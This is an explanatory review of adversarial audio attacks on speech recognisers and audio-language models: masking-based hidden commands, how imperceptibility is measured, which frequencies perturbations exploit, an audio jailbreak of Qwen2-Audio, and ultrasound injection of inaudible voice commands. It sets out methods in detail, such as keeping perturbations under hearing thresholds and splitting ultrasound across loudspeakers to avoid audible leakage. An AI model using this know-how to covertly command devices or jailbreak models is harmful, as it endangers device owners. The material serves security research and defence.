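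One attack on the speech recognition toolkit Kaldi first makes Kaldi's feature extraction part of the neural network, so that gradients reach the raw audio samples. Forced alignment, an existing Kaldi tool, then chooses which frames should carry which sounds of the target sentence, so that the target fits the original audio as well as possible. At every step of gradient descent, the attack calculates how far the perturbation is from the hearing threshold at each time and frequency, and multiplies the gradient there by a factor between 0 and 1. This factor lets the perturbation grow where it is well below the threshold and stops its growth where it has reached the threshold. A second factor favours the times and frequencies with the highest thresholds.

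Because the thresholds proved very tight, the researchers added an allowance λ, in decibels, by which the perturbation could exceed them. The table gives their results after 500 steps for about 70 recordings of read newspaper text. The WER here compares Kaldi's output with the attacker's target, so a low figure means a successful attack.

| Allowance λ | WER against the target | Average excess over the thresholds | SNR of successful examples |
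|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2% | 10.1 dB | 15.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 11% | 6.5 dB | 17.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36% | 5.5 dB | 21.8 dB |
| 0 dB | 138% | 3.1 dB | 19.4 dB |

When the perturbation was not allowed to exceed the hearing thresholds, the attack usually did not succeed within 500 steps. The perturbation still exceeded them slightly, because changing one frequency also affects neighbouring frequencies. Forced alignment reduced both the word error rate (WER) and the excess. At λ = 20 dB, the WER fell from 64% to 36% and the average excess from 7.0 to 5.5 dB.

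The paper's 98% success rate comes from a more lenient test. Schönherr and colleagues paired clips and targets at random, 100 times for each setting, and excluded targets with more than six speech sounds per second of audio. They ran each attack until Kaldi returned the exact target, for up to 5,000 steps. The attack did best on speech with an allowance of 40 dB, where it failed twice, and worst on music with no allowance, where it failed nine times. It could therefore still succeed under strict thresholds, but it needed more steps, and each step can add noise.

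Two listening tests took place in a soundproofed room, with participants wearing headphones. In one, 22 people typed out what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the original clips and 12.61% for the altered ones, and nobody detected the hidden sentence. They also recognised no speech when they heard the perturbation alone.

In the other test, 30 people rated several versions of a clip from 0 to 100 against the original, with an unmarked copy of the original among them. The researchers excluded the ratings of three people who could not reliably pick out the best or worst version. The rest rated the examples made with thresholds clearly above those made without, but they usually rated the originals higher than both. The altered versions often scored about as high as the original in only one of nine sets, a recording of twittering birds. So listeners could not understand the command,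 but they could usually hear that something was wrong with the clip.

Vadillo and Santana point out that this kind of rating test, called MUSHRA, suits medium-sized defects and that other tests exist for very small ones. Its scores are therefore unreliable for distinguishing a barely audible perturbation from one just below the threshold of hearing.

### Penalising what exceeds the threshold

Qin and colleagues put the threshold into the loss itself. For a frame with N samples, they minimise:

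ℓ(x + δ, t) + α · (average over the N/2 + 1 frequencies of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0))

The first term is the cross-entropy loss for the target text t. In the second, p(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k, and θ(k) is the masking threshold of the original recording. Energy below the threshold adds nothing to this term. In the example above, the added tone would contribute nothing at 1,500 Hz and 14 dB at 800 Hz. The weight α sets the importance of hiding the perturbation relative to fooling the recogniser.

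Minimising both terms from the start worked badly because it was too hard to push a large perturbation under the threshold while still fooling the network. Qin and colleagues therefore ran their capped first-stage attack alone for 1,000 steps, then removed the cap and minimised the full loss for 4,000 steps. They started α at 0.05, raised it by a fifth every 20 steps if the attack was succeeding, and cut it by a fifth every 50 steps if the attack was failing. The perturbation could end up louder than in the first stage, as long as the speech masked the extra energy.

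To keep the optimisation stable, they dropped the logarithms and compared powers instead of decibels. The penalty for exceeding a 60 dB threshold by 6 dB is then 100,000 times the penalty for exceeding a 10 dB threshold by 6 dB, although a listener might notice either. Faint sounds are therefore only weakly penalised where the threshold is low, which may be one reason some perturbations stayed audible.

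On 1,000 audiobook recordings, the attack made Lingvo return the exact target sentence every time. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

The listening tests that exposed Carlini and Wagner's perturbations also covered the masked ones. Qin and colleagues had recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and removed three who got obvious control questions wrong. Each person answered one of three questions about 20 sets of clips:

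| Question | Unaltered clips | Masked perturbation | Carlini and Wagner's perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any background noise? | 19% yes | 23% yes | 66% yes |
| Which of these two is the original? | – | 66% correct | 82% correct |
| Are these two clips identical? | 85% yes | 76% yes | 24% yes |

When people heard one clip on its own, the difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. This is how someone would normally hear an altered recording, without the original for comparison. People heard the difference more easily when they compared clips side by side. If those who hear no difference simply guess, a score of 66% means that they heard one in about a third of the comparisons. They also improved slightly with practice, by about three percentage points between the first and second halves of the test. The paper's phrase "effectively imperceptible" therefore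 describes the first test better than the second.

Masking also failed to hide perturbations that Qin and colleagues had built to survive simulated room acoustics. Listeners reported noise in 83% of their answers about these clips. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) still describes attacks through loudspeakers as typically detectable by ear.

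### The case against a single loudness cap

*Beyond $L_p$ clipping* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should not have applied the norms used for images, such as a cap on the largest change, to sound. Cutting off a waveform at a fixed height distorts it and adds harmonics, which people find unpleasant. A cap also treats all frequencies alike, even though the same level can be inaudible at one frequency and obvious at another. The second objection is stronger, since a perturbation is often noise-like already and a few extra harmonics may not stand out.

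Their alternative adjusts each frequency separately, like a stereo equaliser. At each step they compute the sign of the gradient for every audio sample, convert the result to frequencies, scale each frequency to the masking threshold and convert back to a waveform. On 100 audiobook recordings with 50 targets each, this produced the exact target in every case on DeepSpeech and in 76% of cases on Wav2Letter, a recogniser that works on raw samples. Carlini and Wagner's attack also fell short of 100% on Wav2Letter. As printed, the algorithm limits each step separately, so the sum of up to 1,000 steps could still exceed the threshold.

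Abdullah and colleagues also claim that earlier masking attacks could not work on recognisers like Wav2Letter, which have no built-in frequency analysis. The claim is true of Schönherr and colleagues' method, which scales the gradient inside the recogniser's feature extraction, and its developers confirmed this, according to Abdullah and colleagues. The claim does not seem to be true of Qin and colleagues' method, which computes the penalty from δ itself and so needs the recogniser only to supply a gradient for each sample.

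In the paper's listening test, between 83% and 97% of 100 online participants judged Carlini and Wagner's version of a clip noisier than the equalised one. This is good evidence that masking reduces audible noise, but participants did not compare the equalised clips with the originals. The paper defines imperceptibility as people being unable to "semantically distinguish" the two, so a clip with an audible hiss can still count as imperceptible if listeners hear the same meaning.

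### Unintelligible or unnoticed?

Many claims of inaudibility rest on whether listeners can make out the hidden command, which is a much easier standard for an attacker to meet than making the altered clip indistinguishable from the original. *SirenAttack* (2019) calls its attack stealthy. In its listening test, participants heard short spoken commands and recognised the original word in 92.0% of the altered clips, compared with 93.5% of the unaltered ones. Nobody heard the attacker's word, but 38.5% of participants found the altered clips a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy.

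*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) also treats people's failure to identify the hidden words as evidence that they barely notice the perturbation. Its researchers played each of six altered clips to 25 people, told them that it contained hidden words and asked them to choose from eight phrases. For five of the clips, only one or two people chose the right phrase, fewer than the three or so expected from guessing. The paper concludes that the clips "sound like mere noise" and are almost unnoticeable, but people can notice noise without recognizing any words in it.

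*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) measured separately whether listeners noticed an added voice and whether they understood it. It used ordinary speech mixed into videos at different volumes instead of an optimised perturbation. At a quarter of full volume, 16 listeners noticed the voice in 69.6% of their ratings but understood all its words in only 4.3%. The attack on an audio-language model succeeded 32.3% of the time at that volume, compared with 18.3% when the voice was muted. At a twentieth of full volume, listeners missed the voice in 77.3% of ratings, and the attack succeeded 21.9% of the time, only slightly more often than with the voice muted.

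Some recent work openly aims for less than inaudibility. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) uses masking but claims "harmlessness, rather than true imperceptibility", and likens its noise to that of a café or street. In *GhostPrefix* (2026), 20 listeners who did not know there was an attack judged attack sounds mixed in with recordings of traffic, alarms and door knocks. This kind of test measures whether the sounds arouse suspicion, which may be what matters to an attacker in a noisy place, but not whether people hear them.

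### Can a formula replace the listeners?

Listening tests are slow, so researchers often report automatic scores such as signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) instead. Schönherr and colleagues' results show why SNR is an unreliable measure of how audible a perturbation is. Their examples with no allowance for exceeding the hearing thresholds had a worse SNR than those with a 20 dB allowance, but exceeded the thresholds by less. Listeners also rated them slightly higher, although the difference in ratings was not significant.

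PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) is an algorithm that predicts how people would rate speech, on a scale from about −0.5 to 4.5. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) adopted it, arguing that it makes listening tests unnecessary. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) used both PESQ and SNR, but cautioned that nobody knew how closely either follows human hearing. Automatic scores remain common. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) reports SNR and two predictors of quality and intelligibility. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) disguises its perturbation as reverberation and reports SNR and a measure of spectral difference.

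Adversarial audio can score high for intelligibility but lower for sound quality. The clips in *TransferBreaker* have an SNR of 27 dB, so the perturbation has about 1/500 of the speech's power. They score 0.97 out of 1 on STOI, which predicts how well people can understand speech, but only 3.0 out of about 4.5 on PESQ, which predicts how people would rate its quality. *TransferBreaker* attributes the lower PESQ score to a steady hiss that may be faintly audible between words. The hiss doesn't stop people from following the sentence, so the STOI score remains high.

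A quality score learned from data can also be manipulated. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) constructed perturbations that shift the ratings of a neural network trained to judge speech quality. An attacker who optimises against such a network may fool both it and the recogniser.

Earlier work treated a perturbation as acceptable if its peak level was below −32 dB. Vadillo and Santana found that a perturbation could be easy to hear even below that level, and their own measure sometimes rates the perturbation as louder in the clip where the peak measure rates it as quieter. In one pair of clips, the peak measure gives −30 dB for the first and −32 dB for the second, while theirs gives −13 dB and −7 dB. They later extended the study to 36 listeners, according to SoS-VO's *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning*.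 In an article from the University of the Basque Country, Vadillo says that the problem remains open and that different kinds of audio will probably need different measures.

Listening tests have limits too. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) notes that online studies cannot control participants' hearing or equipment, and that a claim of imperceptibility calls for a soundproofed room and known headphones. Its own online study tested only whether the altered clips were plausible. Schönherr and colleagues met both conditions but asked listeners for transcripts and quality ratings. Qin and colleagues asked directly whether two clips were identical, but did so online, where participants could have used any headphones at any volume.

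## Do high frequencies do the work?

People often describe adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, base a defence on the observation that perturbations "often lie in the high frequency range". Here "high frequency" means roughly 4 to 8 kHz, the upper half of the band that a 16 kHz file can hold, not ultrasound. Perturbations do often appear in this range, but their presence there doesn't show that the attack depends on those frequencies.

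### Where a perturbation stands out

Speech has most of its energy at low frequencies. Vowels are weak above 4 kHz, and only hissing consonants such as "s" are strong there. But if the attacker limits only the size of each sample in the perturbation, no frequency is favoured, and the perturbation can spread evenly across frequencies, like white noise. Half the energy of white noise between 0 and 8 kHz is above 4 kHz, where speech is weakest.

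*On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (Chen, 2022) gives an example from systems that check who is speaking, in which the perturbation's energy was spread almost evenly over time and frequency. In a 32-millisecond pause, the energy above 7 kHz was 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ in the original recording and 5.6 × 10⁻³ in the altered one, about 730 times as much, or 29 dB. While the person was speaking, the same perturbation hardly changed the waveform. The attack method probably helped to spread the energy, because it moved each sample according to the sign of its gradient, regardless of the gradient's size, and estimated the gradients from random trial changes. An attack that computes exact gradients might produce a less even spectrum.

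In *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, Nielsen and Tan (2022) examined a recording of "I don't know you from Adam" that Carlini and Wagner's method had altered using exact gradients. The change was relatively more prominent at high frequencies because the speech had little energy there. Detectors with finer resolution at high frequencies also recognised altered recordings better than those with the usual mel spacing.

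Attackers may have another reason to use high frequencies. Pizarro and colleagues point out that the ear's critical bands are wider there, so people find it harder to tell two high-pitched sounds apart.

These observations explain why a perturbation is easy to find at high frequencies and perhaps easy to hide there, but they do not show that the recogniser responds to the high-frequency part of the perturbation.

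### What the logarithm does to quiet bands

A better argument for the claim is that the logarithm in the recogniser's log-mel spectrogram enlarges changes in quiet bands. If the speech in a band has power P and the perturbation adds power p, the natural logarithm of the band's power rises by ln(1 + p/P), ignoring phase. The table shows this rise for a perturbation of power 0.0001 in a loud band and a quiet one.

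| | Loud band | Quiet band |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the speech | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Power of the perturbation | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Rise in the logarithm, ignoring phase | 0.0001 | 0.69 |
| Rise in the logarithm if the waves line up | 0.02 | 1.39 |

If phase is ignored, the quiet band's entry changes almost 7,000 times as much as the loud band's. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* makes the same general point that a small change to the waveform can cause a large change in the features.

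The last row shows that this calculation exaggerates the advantage of quiet bands. Power is the square of amplitude, so in the loud band the perturbation has an amplitude of 0.01 and the speech has an amplitude of 1. If their waves rise and fall together, the amplitudes add up to 1.01 and the power becomes 1.0201, which raises the logarithm by 0.02. In the quiet band, both amplitudes are 0.01, so the combined power is four times the original and the logarithm rises by 1.39, only about 70 times as much as in the loud band. Unlike random noise, an optimised perturbation can align its waves with the speech in this way. It can also cancel the speech in a quiet band, which greatly lowers the logarithm.

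*Trainable Frontend For Robust and Far-Field Keyword Spotting* (2016) notes that the logarithm has no finite value at zero power, and that much of its range covers silence, which is probably the least informative part of a recording. Engineers therefore set a minimum power or add a constant to every power before taking the logarithm. With a constant of 0.001, the quiet band's entry in the example would rise by 0.09 instead of 0.69.

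According to the documentation page *log mel spectrogram*, Whisper sets a floor 80 dB below the loudest entry and raises every entry below the floor to that level. The quiet band in the example is 40 dB below the loud one, so the floor would not protect it. If a band were 90 dB below, a perturbation would not change the table until it raised the band's power above the floor.

The logarithm magnifies small changes in quiet bands at any frequency. All the bands are quiet during a pause, and the high bands are loud during an "s". The mel spacing also puts only about 20 of the 80 bands above 4 kHz.

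### Attacks at lower frequencies

Several attacks have succeeded with little or no energy in the upper half of the band. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* kept its perturbation between 1 and 4 kHz. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026), the perturbations have most of their energy at about 1.8 to 2.5 kHz and almost none above 4 kHz. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) avoids both the high and low bands. Its altered clips scored higher on automatic quality measures than clips with random noise of the same energy.

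*Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the Lens of Adversary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compared frequency bands directly. The model labels sounds such as sirens, music and speech in ten-second YouTube clips. Its input is a table with 64 mel bands, and the untargeted attack added the same noise pattern to part of this table for every recording. The researchers limited the total size of the noise and measured the damage by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the model ranks the correct labels.

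| Bands with added noise | Score, weaker noise | Score, stronger noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.392 | 0.392 |
| All 64 | 0.262 | 0.104 |
| 0–20 (lowest) | 0.192 | 0.077 |
| 20–40 | 0.223 | 0.084 |
| 40–64 (highest) | 0.266 | 0.121 |

Noise in the lowest bands did the most damage. Li and colleagues concluded that the model relies heavily on these bands, but that small changes can upset the features it uses there. When they capped the change to each table entry instead of the total change, noise in all three groups of bands did similar damage. They thought this version of the attack was too strong to reveal differences.

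In the table, noise in the lowest 20 bands did more damage than noise in all 64, even though an attack on all 64 could have changed only the lowest 20. The optimisation must therefore have missed the most damaging noise for all 64 bands, and it may have come closer to the best noise in some bands than in others. The study also changed the features directly, and there may be no waveform that produces exactly those changes. The results are good evidence that low frequencies can be vulnerable, but weak evidence about how much more vulnerable they are than higher ones in a speech recogniser.

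Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe adversarial noise as "not localized to any particular frequency band". They altered clips to fool a model that recognises single spoken words, then added random noise to altered and normal clips until the model changed its answer. The altered clips usually needed less noise. This difference identified them better when the added noise was between 0 and 2 kHz (F₁ score 0.913) than when it was between 6 and 8 kHz (0.865). The F₁ score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of altered clips caught. If the perturbation worked mainly through the highest frequencies, noise there should disrupt it most. However, low-frequency noise also interferes more with the speech itself, so the comparison does not show exactly where the perturbation lies.

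*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) ran a similar test on images and found little difference between bands. It restricted attacks on vision-language models to either low or high spatial frequencies, which correspond to gradual and fine changes across an image. The results for the two bands differed by about three percentage points on one measure of success and by less than one on the other.

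### Removing one band at a time

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, examined the frequencies in one existing attack on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes sound directly as input. The attack caps the size of each sample and does not use masking. Success means that the model carries out a request it should refuse, as judged by a second language model. On 520 spoken requests, the attack's success rate was 0.767, compared with 0.008 for the unaltered recordings.

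Chen and colleagues computed the frequencies of the perturbation δ in short overlapping frames, set those in one band to zero, converted the result back to a waveform and added it to the original recording. The recording stayed intact, so missing speech could not explain any change in the result. They did this for each of eight bands of equal width in mels. The table also gives the perturbation's energy per kilohertz, calculated from their figures.

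| Band removed | Share of δ's energy | Share per kHz | Success rate without the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–344 Hz | 10% | 29% | 0.24 |
| 382–725 Hz | 9% | 26% | 0.17 |
| 764–1,117 Hz | 7% | 20% | 0.29 |
| 1,162–1,656 Hz | 10% | 20% | 0.14 |
| 1,722–2,455 Hz | 11% | 14% | 0.11 |
| 2,554–3,640 Hz | 15% | 13% | 0.07 |
| 3,786–5,396 Hz | 15% | 9% | 0.09 |
| 5,613–8,000 Hz | 24% | 10% | 0.05 |

Removing the top band cut the success rate from 0.767 to 0.054, but removing any other band also cut it to 0.29 or less. The top band contains the most energy because it covers about seven times as many hertz as the bottom one, even though the perturbation is almost three times as dense at the bottom of the range. A band's share of the energy alone closely predicted the damage from removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean the same order. The effect of removing the top band may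 therefore reflect how much energy it contains rather than its high frequencies.

Other ways of dividing the spectrum also weaken the case for the top band. With eight bands of equal width in hertz, removing any one of them left a success rate of at most 0.30. With eight bands of equal energy, the rate was between 0.07 and 0.16 whichever band was missing. (A different language model judged the replies in these two tests, so small differences from the main figures mean little.)

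Chen and colleagues then divided the spectrum into 16 bands of roughly equal energy. Removing a narrow band at 7,520–7,960 Hz had the largest effect, reducing the success rate to 0.10. However, this band had slightly more energy than the others, and the researchers had not run a matched test that removed the same amount of energy from random places. They call the result unresolved. It could reflect a real sensitivity near the top of the range, or only how they divided the spectrum.

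For the eight original bands, they did run matched tests, in which they removed the same number of points with the same total energy, but scattered across time and frequency. Removing a continuous band always damaged the attack more than removing scattered points, but the difference was largest at low frequencies. At high frequencies, the attack almost always failed after either kind of removal. So the test does not single out the top band, although success rates near zero leave little room to measure a difference there.

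Pizarro and colleagues' filter needs the same kind of comparison. They trained a recogniser on spoken digits and attacked it to make it output chosen digit sequences. They then put a filter that removes frequencies above about 7 kHz in front of a recogniser trained on filtered speech. The word error rate (WER) measured against the attacker's target rose from 10.46% to 44.32%, while the WER on normal speech barely changed, from 0.79% to 0.80%. The effect on the attack is large for a filter that removes only about 5% of the mel range. But they did not test a filter that removes a similarly wide band elsewhere, and they left attacks designed to get past the filter to future work.

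Their result also shows that part of the attack survives without the highest frequencies. With a WER of 44% against the target, at least 55% of the attacker's digits still appeared in the transcript, although some matched by chance because there are so few possible digits. *Dompteur* likewise warns that an attacker can still hide a perturbation in the band that remains after a filter removes the highest and lowest frequencies.

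### High tones that never reach the model

High frequencies can also help an attacker by affecting only the listener. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) distorted commands that recognisers already transcribed correctly, to make them unintelligible to people without changing the transcript. One of their four distortions adds tones above 8 kHz. Speech systems normally filter out such tones before computing features, so the tones can confuse people without affecting the model.

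Another distortion reverses the samples within very short windows, down to about a millisecond. Reversing a window changes the phase of each frequency but not its magnitude, and most features depend on magnitude. The recogniser's frames are longer than these windows, so its features stay similar but not identical. The researchers also randomised phases directly and sped up the speech. They produced, without any knowledge of the models, about 20,000 distorted clips that recognisers transcribed correctly.

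The researchers compared the spectrum of one of their clips with that of a hidden command from Carlini and colleagues' 2016 study. The older command was strongest at low frequencies, while their clip was strong across the whole spectrum. They argue that the extra high-frequency sound draws attention away from the speech and, if loud enough, masks it. The masking claim is doubtful because high-frequency sound is poor at masking the lower frequencies where speech lies. The extra sound may still distract people, but the researchers relied on earlier hearing research and did no formal listening test.

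### Necessary, sufficient or convenient?

Attacks using only frequencies below 4 kHz have worked, so high frequencies are not necessary. The removal tests are consistent with this because they removed part of a finished perturbation, whereas an attacker who knows that a band is unavailable can compute a new perturbation without it.

Chen and colleagues also recomputed the attack on only 20 requests, restricting which frequencies it could use. With all frequencies available, it succeeded on 19. When they limited it to random selections of about half the frequencies, the average success rate was still 0.86. This suggests that the attack can succeed with many different sets of frequencies. They did not recompute it with only the top band excluded, which would have been the most direct test of whether this attack needs high frequencies.

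High frequencies were not sufficient in this attack either. Keeping only the top band of a finished perturbation gave a success rate close to zero. Recomputing the perturbation using only that band gave a rate of 0.25. Adding the 764–1,117 Hz band, which failed completely by itself, raised the rate to 0.40. A better optimiser might achieve a higher rate with a single band, so these figures are not upper limits.

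Noise also has to follow the right pattern. *Adversarial Example Devastation and Detection on Speech Recognition System* (2021) says that small random noise has little effect on normal recordings because it "lacks a direction". In its example, DeepSpeech gave the same transcript for a normal recording with or without such noise. For an adversarial version with the noise added, DeepSpeech returned "he had regark suting greacy watch water all yer", a garbled form of the speaker's actual sentence.

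The evidence therefore suggests that high frequencies are convenient for attackers. When an attack limits only how much each audio sample can change, the quiet upper bands are an easy place to make large changes to the features. Other limits can favour other frequencies. For example, a masking threshold allows the most added energy where speech is loud, usually at lower frequencies.

### Why recognisers respond to sounds that people miss

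Researchers have proposed several explanations other than pitch for why the recogniser responds to changes that people hardly notice, and more than one may be correct.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features". These patterns in the training data help a model predict the right answer, but people do not understand them and small changes can reverse them. On this view, a model learns them because training rewards correct answers, whatever cues the model uses. They showed that such features are widespread in standard datasets, but their evidence comes from images.

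Li and colleagues interpret their audio results the same way, since the low bands were both useful to the model and easy to attack. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because large enough changes to a robust feature would also affect a model. A stronger test is whether models trained on similar speech share the same weaknesses. In Chen and colleagues' audit, perturbations did not transfer in either direction between the audio-language models Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. This result does not support the idea of shared features, but one attack on two models cannot rule it out.

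The audit offers some support for Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, in which many tiny changes add up. Chen and colleagues ranked the bands by how strongly the attack's loss responded to small changes in each, and this order had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the order from the removal test. But a band's share of the energy predicted the removal-test order almost as well, so these gradients add little independent evidence.

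Another test in the audit is hard to reconcile with a simple linear account. Removing the 764–1,117 Hz band cut the attack's success rate to 0.29, while turning down the whole perturbation by 13% left it at about 0.75 or higher. If the model responded linearly and each band contributed in proportion to its energy, removing the band would weaken the attack's effect by 7%, and turning down the perturbation would weaken it by 13%. The bands may not contribute in proportion to their energy, and different language models judged the two tests, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the frequencies work in combination, which would not happen in a purely linear model.

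Another explanation is that recognisers learn without the limits of a human ear. A log-mel spectrogram keeps an entry for a quiet sound even when a louder one masks it for people. In the earlier example, a 96 dB tone at 1,000 Hz hides anything below about 59 dB at 2,000 Hz. Whisper's floor is 80 dB below the loudest entry, or roughly 16 dB here. Sounds between about 16 and 59 dB at 2,000 Hz would therefore be inaudible to people but still change the spectrogram, and ordinary training does not teach the model to ignore them.

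This explanation has the most direct support for speech. Qin and colleagues' masked perturbations fooled the recogniser every time, although listeners could hear some of them. *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR* (2024) built some of the ear's limits into the recogniser. One set of features imitates frequency masking, and another imitates lateral suppression, in which a strong response at one frequency weakens the response at neighbouring ones. Both made recognisers significantly more resistant to adversarial perturbations than log-mel features did, with a similar WER on clean speech. Such a gain from changing the front end would be less expected if recognisers were vulnerable only because of non-robust features or linearity in the network. However, new features can also make an attack harder to optimise without removing the weakness, so the gain does not show how much of the vulnerability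 arises because recognisers lack the ear's limits.

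## How can ultrasound reach a speech recogniser?

A recogniser keeps nothing above 8 kHz, and a filter removes ultrasound before the converter takes its samples. Ultrasound can still carry an attacker's speech to the recogniser because the microphone itself makes a copy of that speech at ordinary frequencies before the signal reaches the filter. In 2017, researchers used this effect to start a video call on an iPhone and to switch an Android phone to airplane mode.

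### The squared term

Between a microphone's thin membrane and the converter, an amplifier strengthens the voltage and a low-pass filter removes frequencies above the audible range. In an ideal microphone, the voltage would be exactly proportional to the sound pressure, and the output would contain only the frequencies that came in. Real microphones deviate slightly from this. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, describe the deviation with a squared term:

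output = A · s(t) + B · s(t)²

Here s(t) is the incoming sound, A is the ordinary gain, and B is the much smaller gain of the squared term. Squaring a sound creates frequencies that it did not contain. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, give the example of two tones at 38 and 40 kHz. The square of their sum includes the product of the two tones, and a product of cosines is equal to a sum of cosines:

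2 · cos(a) · cos(b) = cos(a − b) + cos(a + b)

The product therefore contains tones at the difference, 2 kHz, and the sum, 78 kHz. Squaring each tone separately adds tones at 76 kHz and 80 kHz, plus a constant. The filter removes everything above about 24 kHz, so the recording contains a 2 kHz tone that was not in the original sound.

The waveform shows the same result. Two tones that are 2 kHz apart drift in and out of step 2,000 times a second, so their combined strength pulses at that rate. In a linear microphone, the positive and negative halves of each rapid vibration cancel out in the filter, leaving nothing. Squaring makes both halves positive, so they no longer cancel, and their average follows the pulses.

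To send speech, an attacker uses amplitude modulation, the method that gives AM radio its name. A steady ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, becomes stronger and weaker in step with the speech waveform v(t):

s(t) = (1 + v(t)) · cos(2πft)

Here f is the carrier frequency. The square of this is (1 + v)² · cos²(2πft), and cos² is equal to a half plus a vibration at twice the carrier frequency. The filter removes the vibration and leaves:

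(B/2) · (1 + 2v(t) + v(t)²)

The constant 1 carries no sound. The term 2v is a copy of the speech, and v² is a distortion of it. If v swings between −0.5 and 0.5, the copy peaks at 1 and the distortion at 0.25, so the speech remains intelligible. The filter cannot remove the copy because it is already at frequencies the microphone is meant to record.

The square also explains why these attacks need strong ultrasound. Halving the amplitude of the incoming sound halves the ordinary output but cuts the recovered speech to a quarter. In open air, the amplitude of a sound falls by about half each time the distance doubles, so a spoken command loses about 6 dB while a command recovered from ultrasound loses about 12 dB. Air also absorbs ultrasound more strongly than speech.

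Zhang and colleagues tested the principle on two common types of microphone, using a 2 kHz tone on a 20 kHz carrier, and the 2 kHz tone appeared in the output of both. They measured the signal before it reached the amplifier, which suggests that the microphone element contributes to the effect. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, attribute it mainly to the amplifier. A filter between the microphone element and the amplifier would help as a defence only if the amplifier were responsible.

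The recovered speech is somewhat distorted. Zhang and colleagues compared recordings of the word "Hey" with the original using mel-cepstral distortion, which measures the difference between two sets of MFCC features. The score was 3.1 when an ordinary loudspeaker played the word and 7.6 when it arrived by ultrasound. Speech recognisers can usually handle speech that scores below 8.

### The first tests on devices

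Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 16 models of phone, computer, watch, smart speaker and car, with seven recognition systems. They tested wake words such as "Hey Siri" separately from commands, and woke the assistant by hand before testing the commands. An attempt counted as a success only if the device transcribed every word correctly. The table gives the greatest distances at which the attack worked on some of the devices, measured in an office with a powerful laboratory source.

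| Device | Assistant | Command (cm) | Wake word (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | Siri | 175 | 110 |
| iPhone 5s | Siri | 7.5 | 10 |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Siri | failed | 2 |
| iPhone 7 Plus | Siri | 18 | 12 |
| Apple Watch | Siri | 111 | 164 |
| Nexus 7 | Google Now | 88 | 87 |
| Galaxy S6 edge | S Voice | 36 | 56 |
| Huawei Honor 7 | HiVoice | 13 | 14 |
| ThinkPad T440p | Cortana | 58 | 8 |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 | 165 |
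| Audi Q3 | built-in system | 10 | not tested |

The distances vary more than twentyfold between iPhones running the same assistant, so the microphone and its circuits matter more than the recogniser. According to the paper's text, every device recognised the commands, but its results show that the iPhone 6 Plus did not, and that phone is the example of a resistant microphone in the section on defences.

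The ultrasound level was very high, at 125 dB measured 10 cm from the source. The Apple Watch needed about 106 dB to recognise a dictated phone number on every attempt, and the Galaxy phone needed about 114 dB. Background noise interfered, especially with longer commands. With noise at the level of a busy street, the watch recognised "Hey Siri" nine times out of ten, but "Turn on airplane mode" only three times out of ten.

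These results show that the effect was widespread in 2017, but the devices are now about a decade old, so the distances cannot be assumed to apply to current microphones. In a 2024 study by other researchers, four phones, including an iPhone 14 Pro, still recovered speech from ultrasound at 50 cm.

### Why a longer range makes the attack audible

An attacker can extend the range by turning up the ultrasound. But loudspeakers are nonlinear too, so one playing strong modulated ultrasound also produces a copy of the speech that people nearby can hear. Roy and colleagues confirmed this by having five volunteers walk around a building and note where they heard the command. Earlier attacks avoided the problem by keeping the power low, which limited them to about 1.5 metres from an Amazon Echo. Another attack reached 3 metres but was partly audible.

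Roy and colleagues got around the conflict by playing the carrier and the modulated speech through separate loudspeakers. The copy of the speech comes from multiplying the two signals, so it appears only in a device that receives both. Squaring the carrier alone gives only a constant, and squaring the modulated speech without the carrier gives v² but no v, so neither loudspeaker produces an intelligible copy. The microphone does, because both sounds enter it together.

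The v² that leaks from the second loudspeaker can still be audible. Roy and colleagues therefore divided the speech into frequency bands and played them from different loudspeakers. Because distortion grows with the square of the signal, several weak signals leak less in total than one strong one. They chose the bands so that the calculated leak stayed below the threshold of hearing at every frequency. Dividing the speech reduced the leak from almost 5 dB above the threshold to 5 to 10 dB below it.

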